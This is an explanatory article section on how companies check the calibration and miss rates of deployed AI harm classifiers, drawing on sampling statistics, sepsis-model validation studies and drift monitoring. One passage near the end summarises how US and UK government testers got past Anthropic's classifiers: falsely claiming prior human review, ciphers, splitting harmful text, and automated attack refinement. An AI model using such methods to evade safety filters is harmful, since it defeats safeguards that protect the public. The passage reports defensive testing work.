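Signs of suicidal planning are far more common than police reports. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent appeared in 0.05% of messages, and possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01%.

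With 900 million weekly users, these shares come to about 1.35 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 630,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI would need 7,500 reviewers, each reading for 30 hours a week, to spend ten minutes on each person in the first group. Most of these users can therefore get only an automatic response, such as the number of a crisis line.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates greatly. Like the invented company's base rate, they depend heavily on the false positive rate. If a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% flags 0.07% of users, the true share is about 0.075% at a false positive rate of 0.01%, but only 0.025% at 0.05%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of these conversations, but its post gives no error rates for the estimates.

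Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses in such conversations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They judged whether a response was desirable, not whether the user was in danger, so their agreement doesn't validate the estimated shares. These percentages may also overstate how consistent the ratings were. If clinicians rated 80% of responses as desirable, chance alone would produce 68% agreement.

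These counts also depend on what a company looks for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators once searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. A rise in detected cases could therefore come from better detection, more distress or both.

OpenAI later gave ChatGPT short safety summaries, which carry relevant context from one conversation to another. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a summary could make ChatGPT too cautious with a harmless user in later chats, and it would do more damage if a reviewer relied on it to decide whether to call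 the police.

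## How is calibration checked after deployment?

Companies check a deployed filter mainly by labelling samples of its traffic and trying to get past it. These checks can show how many alarms are false and whether the scores match how often milder, more common harms occur. They can't directly show how many catastrophic exchanges get through, because those are too rare to turn up in a sample of any practical size.

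### What the company can't see

Reviewers usually read only the exchanges that a filter flags. If they read all 50,095 of the invented company's flags, they would find the 95 catastrophic ones and could calculate the filter's precision. But they would find the same 95 whether the filter had missed 5 catastrophic exchanges or 5,000, so they couldn't tell whether its sensitivity was 95% or about 2%.

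Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that person. The known outcomes therefore don't represent all defendants.

The judge may also have noticed something missing from the records. If so, the data may only narrow an algorithm's performance to a range, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). The data can give a single estimate if the records account for which cases get labels and every kind of case has some chance of getting one. A company can meet both conditions by choosing exchanges for review at random, with known probabilities.

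A successful intervention can also make a good predictor look wrong. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk and prompt treatment halves that risk, only about 20 will develop low blood pressure. The model then seems to overstate the risk twofold, although 40% was the correct risk without treatment. If an engineer lowered the scores to 20% to match the outcomes, doctors might stop treating patients who need it.

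Acting on a prediction can also make it appear correct. In another of their examples, a model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. Doctors withhold an artificial lung from anyone below 10%, and the patient dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* similarly finds that a model can stay accurate after deployment while doing harm, and that worse discrimination after deployment may be a sign that the model is helping.

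If an AI company judged its weapons classifier by attacks, ten blocked requests followed by no attack would look like ten false alarms. Labelling the text instead avoids this, because working instructions for a nerve agent are harmful whether or not anyone uses them. However, if the filter cuts off a response midway, only the opening is left to label. The company would have to let the model finish the response in a closed system to see what the user would have received.

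Seeing the classifier's verdict can also bias reviewers' labels towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI recommendations, notes that its labelling form showed people an AI judge's verdict, which biases their answers towards that verdict. Companies can avoid this by hiding the classifier's score from reviewers until they have given a grade.

### How much can a random sample rule out?

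Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds for small *p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

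If reviewers check 30,000 exchanges and find no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, or about 10,000 in 100 million. The invented company's filter misses 5 in 100 million. To show that the rate was no higher than that, reviewers would have to check about 60 million exchanges and find no misses. At one minute each, that would take one person about 500 years of full-time work.

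If one of the 30,000 exchanges were catastrophic, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about one in 1.2 million to one in 5,400.

### Checking more of the risky exchanges

A company can use its labels more efficiently by sampling high-scoring exchanges more heavily and then correcting for it. Each harmful item that reviewers find counts for more if it had a smaller chance of selection:

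$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of exchanges in all traffic, *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if exchange *i* is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the chance the company selected it. Dividing by *p*<sub>i</sub> is called inverse-probability weighting.

In this example, reviewers look for a serious but less rare grade of harm, and check 10,000 exchanges from each of three score bands.

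| Score band | Exchanges | Checked | Each one stands for | Harmful found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Middle | 900,000 | 10,000 | 90 | 20 | 1,800 |
| Low | 99,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100,000,000 | 30,000 | | 220 | 3,800 |

If the true total is 3,800, a simple random sample of 30,000 would contain about one harmful exchange. The stratified sample contains 220, enough to estimate the total in the top two bands to within about 800. It also shows how the frequency of harm changes with the score, which is necessary for checking calibration.

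The estimate is least certain in the low band. Reviewers found no harmful exchanges in their sample from that band, but by the rule of three it could still contain about 29,700, nearly eight times the estimate of 3,800 for all traffic. Finding just one would have raised that estimate to 13,700.

The same problem limits near-miss review, in which people read the exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Suppose four of the company's five missed catastrophic exchanges are among the 50,000 highest-scoring ones the classifier let through. Reviewers who read all 50,000 would find those four and could learn a lot from them. But even if a sample of 30,000 from the rest contained no catastrophic exchanges, there could still be nearly 10,000 more among the rest. Score-based sampling is good at finding mistakes the classifier almost caught, but it can easily miss a catastrophic exchange disguised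 well enough to score very low.

Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small added constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance. The risk score affects only the sampling, so if the score becomes less accurate, the margin of error grows but the estimate isn't systematically wrong.

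The system alerts an engineer when the weekly rate changes by more than a set amount. Pinterest keeps the rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can examine the method but not the results.

### When the labellers make mistakes

Pinterest labels its samples with a language model, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. But when harm is rare, even a very accurate labeller can report many false violations. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false.

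The usual remedy is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which has the same form as the earlier formula for working back from a flag rate to a base rate:

$$\pi = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

Here *m* is the share of items that the labeller calls harmful, *r* is the labeller's sensitivity and *f* is its false positive rate. If *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.1%, a true rate of 0.1% produces a measured rate of 0.19%. Subtracting *f* from the measured rate and dividing by *r* − *f*, which is 0.899, recovers the true rate of 0.1%.

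As with the earlier formula, a tiny error in *f* makes the result useless when the true rate is one in a million. If the company believes *f* is 0.11% when it is really 0.1%, the corrected rate is about −110 in a million, which is impossible.

Negative corrected rates occur in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one estimate of the labeller's false positive rate was based on three examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate is below the labeller's false positive rate, which was 3.2% in that study. For catastrophic harm, this rule would often produce a reassuring zero that reflects the labeller's errors rather than the safety of the traffic.

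*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when *r* is only slightly higher than *f*, because it then divides by a number close to zero. If the labeller finds nothing, the correction has no detections to adjust. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested AI judges on customer transactions handled by AI agents, and on one dataset the judge reported no defects. The paper concludes that a rate near zero from an insensitive judge provides almost no information about the true rate.

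For rare harm, a more practical approach is to have experts check every exchange the labeller flags as harmful. In a sample of one million exchanges, a false positive rate of 0.1% would give them about 1,000 false positives to read. Their review removes nearly all of these, so the company then needs to adjust only for harmful exchanges the labeller missed. That requires an estimate of the labeller's sensitivity to catastrophic content, which the company can test only on invented examples or the few real ones it has.

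### Indirect checks

Anthropic ran its classifiers on live traffic for a month without acting on their scores. This shadow deployment measured the flag rate, but it couldn't measure misses without labels for the unflagged traffic. A company can learn more from such a trial by running an old and a new classifier side by side. Suppose the old one flags 50,000 exchanges, the new one flags 45,000, and 40,000 of these are the same. Experts can then compare the classifiers by labelling the 15,000 exchanges that only one of them flagged, though this won't reveal exchanges that both miss.

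A company can also seed its traffic with known harmful requests sent through ordinary-looking accounts. If the filter catches all 299 of 299 such requests, its miss rate for requests like them is probably below 1%. Seeding can also test human review, such as how long a flag waits before someone reads it. But the results apply only to the kinds of request the testers thought of, and staff must keep the seeded requests out of usage statistics.

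Red-team attacks reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought of. The share of attacks that succeed is useful for comparing versions of a filter under the same test conditions, but it doesn't measure the share of real misuse that gets through.

Appeals reveal only the false alarms that users contest. User reports could reveal misses, but someone who has just obtained help with a weapon has no reason to report it. Companies may also neglect the reports they get. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test in which researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin reported harmful ChatGPT responses through OpenAI's form. Dobi and colleagues found that even for ordinary content, confirmed user reports tracked the measured rate of violations only weakly.

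Scores for milder harm can provide indirect evidence about the scores for catastrophic harm. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100,000 exchanges a 10% chance of serious harm, and experts who label 2,000 of them find serious harm in 60. The true share is about 3%, so the scores are roughly three times too high. If the cause is general overconfidence or a wrong base rate, the scores for catastrophic harm are probably too high as well.

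Good calibration on milder grades is weak evidence that the top grade is well calibrated. The training examples for the top grade come from different sources, and people asking for catastrophic help may disguise their requests more carefully. BingoGuard flagged nearly all of the most severe responses but few of the mildest, so results for one grade may not predict results for another.

Some customers' contracts forbid anyone from reading their traffic. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether a separate model could judge a filter's decisions in that situation. They trained or prompted the model on labelled public datasets and tested it on one it hadn't seen, repeating this for 13 datasets. The three filters were right 58% to 69% of the time. For each filter, the best checking model could tell right decisions from wrong ones 79% to 84% of the time.

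Using checking models to choose which decisions to trust is a real improvement over trusting every decision, but it is far from enough for rare catastrophes. To keep errors to 15%, an operator could have relied on only 37.5% to 52% of the decisions. The checking models' probabilities also became less well calibrated on unfamiliar data. When privacy rules kept even the checking model from reading the text, so that it had to use a scrambled numerical fingerprint instead, accuracy improved by at most three percentage points.

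### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to US hospitals, shows how much outside checks can change the view of a model's performance. Sepsis is hard to recognise early, and prompt treatment saves lives. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

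Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues then tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and got 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model flagged nearly one in five patients, and that only 12% of those patients had or developed sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it missed two-thirds and flagged only 183 whom doctors hadn't already treated in time.

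The gap came largely from different definitions. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a low alert threshold and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of the cases, would have missed even more. Changing the threshold also couldn't have improved how well the model ranked patients by risk.

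University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test, on 77,000 adults, that examined timing more closely. With predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, with only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up doctors' suspicions from the records.

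A harm classifier that reads the whole exchange could take a similar shortcut by learning to flag conversations in which the AI model refused. It would then do well on a test set full of refusals but miss dangerous answers that the model gave. Testing it only on exchanges where the model complied would expose this.

The first version of the Epic sepsis model did little to help doctors act sooner in two Houston emergency departments. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits, of which 7,183 triggered an alert. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun. If any sepsis during the stay counted as a success, 31.4% of the alerts were right. If the sepsis had to begin within six hours after the alert, 7.6% were right and the sensitivity was 14.7%. The looser rule made the same alerts look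 about four times as precise.

Frequent false alarms also cause alert fatigue, in which staff get so used to alarms that they stop paying attention. The number of alarms can rise quickly when conditions change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35% because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker, but the study didn't measure accuracy.

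Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, defines sepsis by a clinical standard, and is trained on each hospital's records before use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The table compares them at a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

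| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Precision | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, and its ranking stayed fairly accurate when the researchers used only scores from before doctors had recognised the sepsis. Most of its alarms were still false, and staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would have reduced the number of alerts but not made them more accurate.

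The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, even though each had tuned the model to its own patients. A company that uses one harm classifier in a chatbot, a coding tool and a developer interface should expect similar differences and check the threshold separately for each product.

The new version probably performs somewhat worse than these results suggest. The study counted sepsis only in patients for whom doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt those orders. The number of sepsis cases didn't rise after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The analysis also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. In August 2025, nearly three years after the new version came out, more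 than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

Sepsis alerts can be useful even when their precision is poor. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and found that patients were 19% less likely to die where hospitals used them. Other improvements in care may explain part of that difference.

### Calibration that drifts

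A model can keep ranking cases well while its probabilities become badly wrong. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011.

| | Average predicted risk | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|
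| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% |

EuroSCORE overstated the risk of death after heart surgery by a factor of 1.4 at the start of the study period and 2.7 at the end, though its ability to rank patients by risk did not steadily decline. Surgery had become safer, and surgeons may have been operating on frailer patients. Models that predicted kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals showed the same pattern between 2003 and 2012. In both cases, anyone who monitored only the area under the ROC curve would have missed the problem.

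Filters can drift for more reasons than these models can. The AI model whose outputs they check changes every few months, users give it new tasks, and attackers try new ways to disguise harmful content.

A common way to detect slow drift is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up the differences between predictions and outcomes and raises an alert when the total passes a limit. Suppose reviewers check 100 exchanges a week that a classifier has scored at 10%, and they find 7 harmful ones instead of the expected 10. One such week could easily be chance. After ten such weeks, the shortfall is 30, about three times the typical random variation, so the scores have probably become too high.

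*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) adapts this method to models whose warnings lead to treatment. It monitors only untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment hasn't changed. This works if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. It also works if any bias in choosing whom to treat stays constant over time.

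Researchers tested the method on a tool that predicts nausea after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was fixed, but a version that they kept retraining stayed calibrated.

The method needs some untreated patients at every level of risk, which for a filter means some exchanges that weren't blocked. If a filter blocks everything above its threshold, a company that relied on outcomes couldn't check its highest scores. Labelling the text of blocked exchanges makes it possible to check them.

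Once a company has found drift, the simplest fix is to refit the conversion from scores to probabilities on recent data. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked better than other ways of updating a model. The difficulty is choosing how much data to use. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* explains that a short window follows changes quickly but may contain too few cases, while a long one may include outdated data. That study chose a window of the latest 2,000 COVID-19 patients.

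Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If the invented company's 100 million exchanges are a month's traffic, its reviewers would confirm 95 catastrophic exchanges a month and reach that number in about one to two months. But all of those exchanges would be above the threshold, so the company could recalibrate its high scores and still miss drift among the exchanges it lets through.

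### Who checks the filters now

Government testers in the US and Britain have had unusually close access to Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute could try early versions of the classifiers, compare protected and unprotected models, read internal documents and see the classifier's scores during testing.

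The testers found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the content could get a request past the classifier entirely. They also hid requests in ciphers, split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces, and built a system that automatically improved a weak attack until it worked on most forbidden questions. One of their attacks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. The account lists types of weakness but gives no miss rates for any severity grade, including catastrophic harm.

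An outside assessor with access to user traffic could avoid relying on the company's own count by drawing a stratified sample and having experts label it. The rule of three would still limit what the assessor could conclude about the rarest harms.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to describe their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* cites this article and states that human oversight and other safeguards reduce mistakes. The letter contains no error rates and refers readers to separate data files. It says those files break down moderation by type of violation, how OpenAI detected it and what restriction followed, which is different from a breakdown by severity.

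TikTok (2025) reports an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items. If this is the share of removals that were correct, about 220,000 removals were mistakes, and the figure doesn't count items that TikTok should have removed but didn't. If it is the share of all decisions that were correct, it could be high simply because most content is harmless.

The EU also runs a public database in which platforms must give a reason for each moderation decision that affects a user. The database makes individual removals easier to study, but it contains only cases where a platform acted, so researchers who use it face the selective labels problem again.
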